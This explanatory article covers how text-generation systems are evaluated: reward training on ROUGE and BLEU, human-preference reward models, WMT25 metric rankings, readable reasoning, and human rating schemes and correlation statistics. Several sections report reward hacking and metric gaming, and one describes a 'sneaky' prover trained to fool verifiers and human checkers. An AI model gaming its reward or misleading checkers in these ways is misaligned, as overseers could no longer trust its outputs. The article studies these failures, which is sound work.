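|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.24 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 45.62 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Three scores, equal weights | 43.36 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
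| Three scores, fitted weights | 42.71 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Human references | n/a | 7.27 | 7.40 |

With fitted weights, relevance rose and readability stayed about the same. Equal weights gave ROUGE-L a larger share of the reward, which produced a higher ROUGE-1 score and less readable summaries. None of the rewards made the summaries more readable than the starting model's. Scialom and colleagues got the highest relevance of any model, 6.80, by also training on the test articles without their reference summaries. A user could do the same with any batch of documents that need summaries.

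### A BLEU gain that raters did not notice

Wu and colleagues tested reward training on Google's translation system in 2016. BLEU works badly on single sentences, so they used a variant, GLEU, as the reward. GLEU counts the runs of one to four words that the output shares with the reference, computes precision and recall, and uses the lower of the two. They also kept the next-word objective, with a weight of 0.017.

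The reward raised the BLEU score of a single English-to-French model from 38.95 to 39.92 but made no real difference for English to German (24.67 before, 24.60 after). Wu and colleagues then combined eight English-to-French models and asked raters fluent in both languages to score translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6.

| Translation | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
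| Neural system before reward training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reward training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | n/a | 4.82 |

Wu and colleagues offered three possible explanations for why reward training raised BLEU by 0.81 points but did not improve the raters' scores. The sample may have been too small, the gain may have been too slight for raters to notice, or BLEU may not match what raters see as quality. We can't tell from the data which is right. The neural system's 3.35-point BLEU lead over the older system came with an extra 0.59 on the raters' scale. At that rate, 0.81 points should have added about 0.14, but the average rating fell by 0.02. This comparison is rough because the two systems work so differently. Wu and colleagues were doubtful enough about reward training to leave it out of their later experiments on Google's own data.

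Unlike the summaries, the translations got no worse. One reason may be that GLEU counts unbroken runs of up to four words, so fragments score lower than they do under ROUGE-L, which allows gaps. The translations were also single sentences, which leave less room for the late drift that Scialom and colleagues saw.

### Training on human preferences

A reward can also come from people's choices. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using a filtered set of 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had added their own summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Paid labellers read a post with two summaries and chose the better one, judging how faithfully it would inform someone who read only the summary. That standard is closer to usefulness than any word count. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers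 agreed with one another (73%).

The data set grew to 64,832 comparisons, on which Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model, a network that gives each summary a single number r. Its loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred summary scores one point higher, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The model therefore learns to put summaries in the order that people would.

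Stiennon and colleagues then trained the summariser by reinforcement learning on this reward, minus a penalty:

R = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the next-word model it started from. The penalty grows as a summary becomes more probable under π than it was under π₀, so it discourages the model from moving far from its original way of writing. β controls the strength of the penalty.

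A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the human references in 61% of comparisons, while a next-word model ten times its size won 43%. The larger preference-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, received the top overall rating of 7 out of 7 for 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for a next-word model of the same size. Its summaries were longer, which labellers tended to favour, but after an adjustment for length it still won about 65% of comparisons with the references.

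Stiennon and colleagues also compared ROUGE and the reward models as targets without further training. They had the 1.3-billion-parameter next-word model write N summaries of each post, for values of N up to 2,048, and kept the one with the highest score. Labellers then compared the selected summaries with the references. With ROUGE as the score, quality peaked at a smaller N and a much lower level than with a reward model, and then declined much faster.

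ROUGE also became less informative as the models improved. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from next-word models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the preference-trained model. The reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of those pairs. However, the comparisons used to train the reward models took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and the final training of the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day).

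### Pushing a learned reward too far

Optimising a learned reward too far can also make summaries worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an early version of their reward model, progressively loosening the penalty for departing from the original model. With light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries better. As optimisation increased, the reward model predicted further gains, but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually the predictions were negatively correlated with their preferences. The reward model had learned from a limited set of comparisons covering a fairly narrow range of summaries, so its scores became unreliable for texts unlike those.

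They also tested the reward models on poor summaries they constructed. The models usually caught shuffled sentences and reversed roles. But when choosing between a post's title and the same title printed twice, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the double title in about 42% of cases, and the smaller one did in about 15%. The repetition adds no information. Ordinary summarisers seldom print a title twice, so this flaw may do little harm when a reward model is only used for grading. But reinforcement learning optimises for the highest score, and it can find flaws that ordinary output never exposes.

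When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Training a summariser on this reward therefore encourages it to write longer summaries than readers want.

### Choosing outputs by a learned metric

A developer can exploit a metric without any further training, as the experiment with N summaries shows. Many translation systems now write several candidate translations and use a learned metric, a neural network fitted to human ratings, to choose among them. One method keeps the candidate with the highest score, computed without a reference translation. Another, minimum Bayes risk decoding, uses the metric to measure how similar the candidates are and keeps the one most similar on average to the others. Both tend to raise the output's score on that metric and on others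 like it.

This has become a problem for the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which ranks translation systems. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that choose outputs in this way. Some entrants had also optimised their models for the metrics used in the ranking, which can inflate scores. The organisers tried to protect the ranking by averaging three learned metrics with scores from two general language models used as judges. But learned metrics tend to agree with one another, so a system that scores well on one often scores well on the rest, and some entrants had used the same kind of language-model judge as a training reward.

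In the automatic ranking for English to Egyptian Arabic translation, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with only 7 billion parameters, came first and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came eighth. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored higher than Gemini on all three learned metrics, but both language-model judges scored Gemini higher, one of them by 84.5 to 75.0.

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) then reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that professional human raters had placed Shy-hunyuan-MT considerably below the top systems, although it had come first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in 14 language pairs. Zheng, Li and colleagues write in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that they trained the system on translations from several larger models and then by reinforcement learning. The organisers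 had warned of such a gap between the two rankings, but these results don't prove that optimising for the metrics caused it. The system was still strong for its size, and was in the top group for 10 language pairs among systems built within limits on size and training data.

Another known weakness of learned metrics that work without a reference is that they can give good scores to fluent text in the wrong language, which is useless to the reader. The organisers therefore named the target language in their instructions to the language-model judges.

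### Reasoning text that the reward ignores

Developers often reward reasoning models only for a correct final answer. This reward is more accurate than ROUGE because a mathematics answer is either right or wrong, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow the working.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero in this way. They rewarded the model for correct answers and correctly formatted responses, but put no constraint on its reasoning. Its score on the 2024 edition of a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning suffered from "poor readability" and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. Guo and colleagues attribute the mixing to the underlying model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages.

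For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues first trained on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style, then applied reinforcement learning that also encouraged the model to keep to one language. Accuracy on the American contest first fell to 59.0%, which they attribute to the small number of examples, and later stages of training raised it to 79.8%. On problems from a Chinese mathematics olympiad, it fell from 88.1% to 58.0% and recovered only to 78.8%. Over the same stages, the model improved greatly on tests of following instructions and of users' preferences, so DeepSeek-R1 became much more useful to ordinary users but remained less accurate on a few hard tests.

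In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked for a similar trade-off across 12 open models and about 84,000 pieces of reasoning. They gave a small model increasingly long opening parts of a larger model's reasoning and asked it to finish the problem each time. They counted the reasoning as easy to use if the small model often reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less usable reasoning (correlation −0.39), and this held after adjusting for length. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the 12 for usability.

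The pattern has clear exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate model, wrote the most usable working, and DeepSeek-R1 came third on this measure. The models also differ in more than their rewards, so the correlation cannot show that reward training caused the difference. Working that helps a small model may not suit a person. Kimi-K2-Thinking's was among the most repetitive of the 12, which most human readers would find tiresome.

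Kirchner and Chen (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, provide more direct evidence about people. Working at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems, they found that training a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to check. To reward checkability as well, they trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and rewarded a larger model, the "helpful" prover, for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In other rounds they rewarded a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, which made the verifier harder to fool. As training went on, people working under a time limit became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's, so the same training can also produce a model that is better at misleading people.

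Requiring one model to be both correct and easy to check can lower its accuracy, a drop that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes avoiding this by dividing the work. One model solves the problem and stays fixed, while a separate translator model learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. Accuracy did not fall, and the solutions were easier to follow on a qualitative reading, but the researchers had not yet measured this improvement with human readers.

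## How do people rate readability and quality?

Paulus and colleagues paid people to rate their summaries, and only those ratings showed that the summaries with the highest automatic scores were hard to read. Researchers collect such ratings in several ways, from a single number for each text to a label for every error in it.

### Fluency and adequacy from 1 to 5

The Orejuela and Kharazi sentences come from an evaluation whose judges used two five-point scales written by the Linguistic Data Consortium, an American supplier of language data. For fluency, a judge read the machine's sentence alone and rated it from 5 ("Flawless English") to 1 ("Incomprehensible"). The judge then saw a reference translation and rated how much of its meaning the machine's sentence expressed, from 5 ("All") to 1 ("None").

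Judges rate fluency before they see the reference because the reference gives away the meaning. A judge who has just read that a plane "will take him to Miami" can mentally correct "which will to Miami, Florida" without noticing the effort. The fluency score is meant to describe how the text reads to someone who hasn't seen the reference.

Judges rate readability and quality in separate questions because a single question would leave each judge to decide how heavily a clumsy phrase counts against a wrong fact. Two judges could then give the same score for opposite reasons. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, trace the distinction to the ALPAC report of 1966, an American review of machine translation that asked about "intelligibility" and "fidelity".

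Fluency and adequacy scores often rise and fall together. The organisers of WMT found this in 2016, so they decided to ask mainly about adequacy and use fluency only to break ties. That was reasonable when bad translations were usually bad in both ways. It suits current models less well because their output can be fluent but factually wrong.

### One score from 0 to 100

In direct assessment, which WMT adopted as its official method in 2017, the rater sees one translation beside the source text or a reference and gives it a score from 0 to 100. Some raters are harsher than others, so WMT also standardised the scores:

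z = (score − the rater's average) ÷ the rater's standard deviation.

Standardizing scores with each rater's own mean and standard deviation turns an 80 from a rater who averages 60, with a standard deviation of 20, into +1. A 95 from a rater who averages 85, with a standard deviation of 10, also becomes +1.

This corrects for harshness but doesn't define what an 80 means. In 2022 WMT therefore added descriptions to the scale, adapted from the Scalar Quality Metric, which runs from 0 ("Nonsense/No meaning preserved") to 6 ("Perfect Meaning and Grammar"). The descriptions raised agreement between raters. Ratings also depend on the comparison text. Raters who compare a translation with a reference may mark down a correct translation because its wording differs, a milder form of BLEU's weakness. Most researchers now prefer bilingual raters who compare the translation with the source.

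### Choosing between texts

In side-by-side evaluation, the rater sees two or more texts written for the same input and picks the better one or ranks them all. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers worked this way, as do visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. WMT used rankings from 2008 to 2016 because ranking took less effort than scoring fluency and adequacy, and raters agreed more often.

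A preference for one text over another doesn't show whether either is good enough to use. A system's win rate also depends on which systems it is compared with. A system that wins half its comparisons against the strongest systems may be better than one that wins 90% against weak ones, so researchers estimate each system's strength with a statistical model, such as the Elo ratings used in chess. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) object in *Contrastive ESA* that these estimates are harder to interpret than average scores.

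### Marking every error: MQM

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) came from European Union research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. A rater, usually a professional translator, reads the source and the translation, highlights each error, and labels it with a category and a severity. In Freitag and colleagues' version, the main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale (local conventions such as date formats). Major errors are real mistakes of meaning or grammar, minor ones are imperfections, and neutral ones are matters of taste.

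Raters mark the errors in each segment (a sentence or paragraph) rather than giving it an overall score. Each major error adds 5 points to the segment's score, each minor one adds 1, and neutral ones add nothing. A minor punctuation error adds only 0.1, and a segment too garbled to mark gets 25. Raters mark at most five errors in a segment, so its score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 25.

Take the machine's sentence "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." A strict rater who knew the intended meaning might mark it like this:

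| Error | Category and severity | Points |
|---|---|---|
| No name before "Appeared" | Accuracy, major | 5 |
| No verb after "will" | Fluency, major | 5 |
| Comma after "plane" | Punctuation, minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | 10.1 |

"When" and "taken", which had lowered the BLEU score most, cost nothing here, while the missing name, which BLEU had ignored, costs 5.

The total still depends on judgement. A rater who thought anyone could guess the missing verb might call the error minor, and the score would fall to 6.1. Freitag and colleagues also had to choose the weights. They tried values from 1 to 10 for major errors and settled on 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and a clear separation of systems. They did not measure whether readers mind a major error five times as much as a minor one.

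MQM measures readability and meaning separately by classifying errors, without asking raters to score each quality. In the English-to-German translations Freitag and colleagues examined, the best machine system lost 0.61 points per segment for fluency errors and 1.40 for accuracy errors. The best human translation lost 0.28 for fluency and 0.47 for accuracy, so the machine was further behind on accuracy.

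### Marking errors, then scoring: ESA

MQM needs specialists, who are expensive and don't exist for some languages. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a lighter method, ESA, in *Error Span Annotation*. Raters highlight errors and mark them minor or major, but do not sort them into categories. If something was left out, they highlight a special "missing" tag. They then score the segment from 0 to 100, with their marks still on the screen.

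Asking raters for an overall score avoids some problems with adding up penalties for errors. Without a cap, MQM would give a text with two major errors −10 and a text twice as long with the same error rate −20. Raters may also have to mark one mistake in two places. When a machine translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for typing in data, the rater had to highlight two separate words to mark the error. The sentence still got an overall score of 70, while a gardening sentence that mistranslated "chard" as "lard" got 17.

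To test ESA, Kocmi and colleagues had raters judge English-to-German translations from 12 machine systems and one human. The median time per paragraph, averaged over raters, was 49 seconds for MQM and 34 seconds for ESA, whose raters were paid half the hourly wage. Two groups using ESA agreed with each other better than two groups using MQM, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.28. This comparison was biased towards ESA, because the two MQM groups used different software and saw the texts in a different order.

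When the same raters repeated the work two months later, consistency was low for both ESA and MQM, and ESA's lead was less clear. Raters' new ESA scores correlated 0.40 with their first ones, against 0.19 for MQM. On a measure that uses only the order of the scores, MQM did better, by 0.21 to 0.15.

### Experts and crowds on the same translations

Freitag and colleagues did much to encourage the move towards professional raters when they collected new ratings of translations from WMT's 2020 evaluation. They took ten translations of each test set, including two or three by people. For each language pair, crowd workers and six professional translators scored the translations from 0 to 6, and another six professionals marked errors with MQM. Some of the English-to-German results are below. WMT's own raters for that pair were researchers and translators rather than crowd workers.

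| Translation | WMT's original rank | Crowd (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human P | 10 | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 5.03 | 3.79 | 2.25 |
| Online-A | 8 | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

Crowd workers gave all the translations high scores. Their highest and lowest averages were 0.46 points apart, compared with 1.84 for the professionals on the same scale. The professionals scored all three human translations above every machine translation, but WMT's original evaluation had ranked one of the three last.

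For Chinese to English, WMT used crowd workers, and the one human translation they rated came last of nine. Freitag and colleagues' crowd workers gave a machine system 5.11, above the two human translations at 5.09 and 5.03. The professionals gave the human translations 4.34 and 4.29 and the best machine system 4.03.

The crowd scored each segment once and the professionals three times, so they differed in more than expertise. But more ratings would make the crowd's averages steadier without lowering them. The results from the two groups of professionals also support each other. The groups used different methods and shared no members, yet their English-to-German rankings differed only in the order of two neighbouring systems.

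### Why ratings vary

Even professionals disagree about what counts as an error. When MQM raters in the ESA study marked the same texts again after two months, only 29% of their errors overlapped at all with ones they had marked before. Kocmi and colleagues also checked that raters were paying attention by planting nonsense in the texts, such as "squirrels tense" in place of "again yesterday". ESA raters scored the damaged text lower in 86% of cases and MQM raters in 78%. Some of the remaining cases may be lapses of attention and others noise.

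Agreement between raters varies widely by language. In the WMT25 findings, Kocmi and colleagues report correlations between raters ranging from 0.17 for English-to-Maasai translation to 0.96 for English-to-Egyptian Arabic. The spread of quality probably explains part of this. Average scores for the Arabic systems ran from 0.9 to 78.5, a difference that is easy to see. The Maasai systems all scored below 10, so raters had only small differences in quality to judge. Neither the raters' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed.

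Averaging more ratings reduces noise slowly. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 100 ratings has a standard error of 20/√100, or 2 points. Halving that takes 400 ratings, about as many as WMT25 collected per system. Its three best English-to-Ukrainian systems averaged 90.3, 90.0 and 89.5, and the organisers could not rank one above another. Rating every system on the same texts helps, because a hard text then lowers every system's average. In 2020, WMT's raters judged different documents for different systems.

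Raters also disagree more when the task is vaguely defined. Zouhar and colleagues gave raters the usual ESA task, then a version with clearer instructions, a tutorial, a scale in steps of five points and a description of each band of scores. For instance, a score of 45 to 60 meant that the text was "usable only after substantial revision". The average gap between two raters' scores fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, but raters took slightly longer on each segment.

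Raters can miss errors when they see sentences without context. The German sentence "Sie haben gestern das Treffen wieder verschoben" means that either "you" or "they" postponed the meeting again yesterday, so a rater who sees it alone cannot tell which English version is wrong. In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their Chinese-to-English system had matched professional translators on news, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers who judged sentences one at a time. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) argues that such raters miss errors that only the surrounding text reveals. Freitag and colleagues' professionals, who could see whole documents, easily distinguished human translations from machine translations.

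### Repeating published evaluations

If ratings are this noisy, published results should be checked by repeating the evaluation, but few evaluations can be repeated. In 2023 Anya Belz, Craig Thomson and colleagues searched for human evaluations of language systems that they could repeat (*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*). Only 13% of the papers they considered were practical to repeat and had enough information available. All but one of the experiments they then selected had flaws that made an exact repeat of doubtful value, so they decided to standardise each experiment and then run it twice.

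*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) describes studies in which researchers loaded the wrong system's output for raters to judge, excluded participants without setting a rule beforehand, or reported numbers that did not match their data. Better raters would not have prevented these errors, which arose in running and reporting the studies.

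The ESA study shows that when the data and methods are available, a repeated evaluation can reproduce the ranking of systems even if the scores differ. Kocmi and colleagues ran MQM again on translations that WMT had rated in 2023. The new raters marked 0.53 errors per segment and the original raters 3.37, so absolute scores from the two groups are hardly comparable. But both groups ordered 74 of the 78 possible pairs of systems the same way, and the ESA raters agreed with the original ranking equally well. The comparison covers one language pair.

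Many researchers never ask people to rate the text their systems generate. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from the 2025 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics and found no human evaluation in 55. The share was higher in an earlier review, where more than 90% of 769 papers had none. Pearmut itself is a free program meant to make ratings easier to collect. On average, five researchers took 11 minutes to set up a small trial with it and at least 19 minutes with other tools.

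### Harder tests at WMT25

Good translations of easy texts look much alike, so the WMT25 organisers chose harder texts. For news, social media posts and speech, they used a neural network to predict, from the source text alone, how well machines would translate each document. They kept the documents with the lowest predicted translation quality and removed garbled ones by hand. Raters then saw the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most, since near-identical translations add little to a ranking.

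Raters for most language pairs used Error Span Annotation (ESA). They saw whole documents, videos and screenshots on screen, and each segment got two ratings. All raters for a language also completed one identical task, which let the organisers estimate how harsh each rater was. Raters for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) instead.

For most segments, at least one system produced a translation that scored 90 or more, but even the best single system often fell short of that. Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this may reflect the difficulty of translation or the raters' taste. Fiction, surprisingly, got the highest scores. The organisers had too few stories to pick hard ones, and a method that counts mistakes can give a high score to a translation that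 has no errors but loses the writer's voice.

WMT25 could not have people rate every system, so it used automatic scores to choose about 18 for each language pair. For Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on the automatic scores but got only 3.2 out of 100 from human raters. GPT-4.1 ranked well below it on the automatic scores but got 77.0 from the raters, close to the human translation's 78.5. Metrics this unreliable may have excluded good systems before anyone read their translations.

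### Contrastive and dynamic rating at WMT26

For its next conference, in October 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every system except obviously broken ones, and to publish no automatic ranking beforehand. It could do this by making each rating cheaper and giving the strongest systems a larger share of the ratings.

Contrastive ESA reduces the work of rating translations. The rater sees several translations of the same document side by side, marks the errors in each and scores each from 0 to 100. The rater reads the source only once, and finding an error in one translation helps them notice it in another. Unlike a ranking, the method gives each translation its own score.

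Zouhar and colleagues tested it with professional translators on English-to-Japanese output from nine machine systems and one human translator. The gaps in the table below are average differences in points out of 100.

| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Gap between two raters | Gap between one rater's two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
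| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations per screen because raters worked fastest and agreed with each other most that way. The time saving is clear, but the evidence on consistency is mixed, because raters matched their own earlier scores slightly better with one translation per screen than with three.

Showing translations side by side could also bias their scores. A translation lost about half a point when a stronger one appeared beside it. Zouhar and colleagues call this negligible, but the top two systems were only 0.6 points apart when raters saw three translations per screen. Random placement should spread the effect evenly, given enough ratings. The layout also changed the human translation's rank, from fifth when raters saw one text at a time to third when they saw three or four.

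Dynamic sampling uses the results so far to choose which systems people rate next. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) start by rating every system on the same few texts. A program then picks each next system at random, with a probability proportional to 1/rank in the current standings. With four systems, the leader has a 48% chance of being picked and the others have 24%, 16% and 12%. The researchers prove that this rule is best if mistakes near the top of the ranking matter most and all systems' scores vary equally. In practice the scores don't vary equally, and the rule keeps picking a leader even when its lead is beyond doubt. They therefore also propose choosing the system whose next rating would add most to confidence in the ranking.

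Plain averages can be unfair when some systems are rated on fewer texts than others. Suppose system A scores 80 on an easy text and 60 on a hard one, while system B is rated only on the hard text and scores 65. A's average of 70 is higher than B's 65, even though B did better on the text they share. Zouhar and colleagues treat each score as the system's quality plus the text's difficulty plus noise, and use this to predict the missing ratings. In this example, their method gives a prediction of 85 for B on the easy text, which raises B's average to 75.

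WMT combined the two methods. According to the call for its error-detection task (WMT, 2026), raters would use contrastive ESA in Pearmut. Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the organisers' findings with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

This scheme gives weaker systems fewer ratings, so their order is less certain than the leaders', but it avoids using a metric to choose which systems people read. WMT also changed what raters should count as an error. Systems now receive instructions with each text, such as to use a formal voice or particular terms, and a fluent, accurate translation that ignores them loses marks.

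## How is a metric checked against human ratings?

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same texts, a procedure called meta-evaluation. Most of the methods come from WMT, which has run such a test every year since 2007. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) recount that history in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics via Soft Pairwise Accuracy* and note that researchers still disagree about how to measure the match between scores and ratings.

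The organisers give the same source texts to a set of translation systems, typically 10 to 15 for each language pair. People rate several hundred or more segments from every system, and each metric scores the same segments. The human ratings form a grid with a row for each system and a column for each segment, and each metric's scores form a matching grid. For a system-level comparison, researchers average each row and check whether the metric and the raters put the systems in a similar order. For a segment-level comparison, they use the individual scores and check whether the metric gives higher scores to the translations that people rated higher.

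### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Suppose that raters and a metric have scored five systems (the numbers are invented).

| System | Human average | Metric score | Human rank | Metric rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 38 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 82 | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 80 | 36 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 78 | 37 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 76 | 34 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how close the points lie to a straight line. If h is a human score, m a metric score, and h̄ and m̄ their averages, then

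r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) ÷ √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²].

The human scores differ from their average of 80 by 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The metric scores differ from their average of 37 by 1, 3, −1, 0 and −3. The products of the paired differences add up to 22. The squared differences add up to 40 for the human scores and 20 for the metric scores, so r is 22/√(40 × 20), or 0.78.

Spearman's correlation, ρ, uses only the ranks. If d is the gap between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems, then

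ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)].

Four systems are one place out, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.80.

Kendall's correlation, τ, compares how the metric and the raters order each pair of systems. Five systems make ten pairs. The metric orders eight of them as the raters do and reverses two (A and B, C and D), so τ is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.60. All three figures describe the same agreement, so the τ of 0.60 does not mean weaker agreement than the r of 0.78.

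Spearman's measure, which WMT used until 2013, ignores the size of a mistake. If the raters had given A 99 instead of 84, the metric's error in scoring B above A would be much worse, but ρ and τ would stay the same. WMT switched to Pearson's measure in 2014 for this reason.

### Single texts and whole systems

Metrics for translation usually agree with people much better at the system level than at the segment level, largely because averaging reduces random error. Suppose that the quality of the systems has a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the metric's score for one segment is the system's quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 20. The correlation between single scores and quality is then 5/√(5² + 20²), or 0.24. Averaging over 400 segments reduces the standard deviation of the error to 1 point and raises the correlation to 5/√(5² + 1²), or 0.98. A metric that ranks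 systems almost perfectly can therefore be nearly useless for deciding whether one document needs correcting. Averaging over more segments does not reduce systematic errors, such as always underrating a certain kind of system.

System-level correlations also rest on very few data points. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (Shimorina, 2018) examined nine programs that turn database facts into sentences, using their texts for 223 inputs. Crowd workers rated each text for adequacy, grammaticality and fluency. Across the roughly 2,000 individual texts, BLEU, METEOR and TER, which counts edits, all correlated significantly with all three ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.73. Across the nine system averages, only the correlation between METEOR and adequacy was significant. With nine data points, a correlation of 0.6 arises by chance roughly one time in ten.

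Segment-level figures can also mislead because some texts are harder to translate than others. In this invented example, two systems translate two texts.

| Source text | Translation | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 90 | 80 |
| Easy | 2 | 94 | 78 |
| Hard | 1 | 50 | 60 |
| Hard | 2 | 54 | 58 |

Pearson's r over all four rows is 0.98, but for each text the metric gives the worse translation the higher score. The high correlation shows only that the metric separates an easy text from a hard one.

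*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) shows that this happens with real data. WMT's 2024 test included a deliberately uninformative metric that reads only the source text, so it gives every translation of that text the same score. When all the English-to-German scores were pooled, it came 13th of 26 metrics. Computing r separately for each segment and averaging the results puts it last, as it should be. But each segment has fewer than 30 translations, and if all of them are perfect except one with a trivial slip, that one translation largely determines the segment's r.

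DiIanni and Deutsch propose taking the difference between every two translations of the same segment, pooling these differences across all segments, and computing a single r. In the example above, a human difference of 4 always goes with a metric difference of −2, so the result is −1. They also tried their measure on repeated human ratings of the 2023 data, which ought to match the original ratings better than any metric does. For English to German, the two repeats ranked first and second. Under the rank-based measure that WMT had been using for segments, they ranked fifth and eighth. The new measure is more sensitive to a single extreme score, but DiIanni and Deutsch accept this because researchers can find and trim such scores.

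### When one system changes the result

The 2005 NIST evaluation shows how much a correlation can depend on a single system. Callison-Burch and colleagues plotted BLEU against the human scores of seven Arabic-to-English entries and reported R², the square of Pearson's r. For the six fully automatic systems, R² was 0.87 for adequacy and 0.742 for fluency. The seventh entry, which English speakers had edited, ranked first in the human judgements but sixth by BLEU score. Including it lowered R² to 0.14 for adequacy and 0.002 for fluency.

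Both sets of figures are correct. The six automatic systems were all phrase-based statistical systems trained on the same parallel texts, and their builders had tuned most of them to raise BLEU. The 0.87 shows that BLEU could rank systems this similar, which is what a developer comparing two versions of one system needs. The 0.14 shows that its scores could be badly wrong for a system of another kind.

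A part-human entry is an odd test of a metric designed for machine output, so Callison-Burch and colleagues also compared three fully automatic French-to-English systems. One was Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules. The other two were statistical systems trained on proceedings of the European Parliament, one on about 14 million words per language and the other on a sixty-fourth of that. They chose the system with less training data because its BLEU score was close to Systran's but still higher. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system for fluency and adequacy. Compared with their ratings, BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran. The test sentences came from the same proceedings, so the statistical systems had probably learned stock phrases that the references also used.

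In the NIST case, the outlier lowered the correlation. An outlier can also raise it, which is harder to notice because people are less likely to question a high correlation. If the invented table of five systems gains a bad sixth system, F, with a human average of 50 and a metric score of 22, Pearson's r rises from 0.78 to 0.98, although the metric separates the five good systems no better than before.

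Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found this in WMT's 2019 data. They identified outliers from the human scores alone, using the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = 1.483 × median of |s − median(s)|, and z = (s − median(s)) ÷ MAD,

where s is a system's human score. They removed any system whose z was above 2.5 or below −2.5. With system F included, the median is 79 and the MAD is 4.4, so F has a z of −6.5 and drops out. The usual formula, based on the mean and standard deviation, gives F only about −2.2, because F itself inflates the standard deviation.

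| Languages | Metric | r, all systems | r, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English to Russian | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |
| Gujarati to English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

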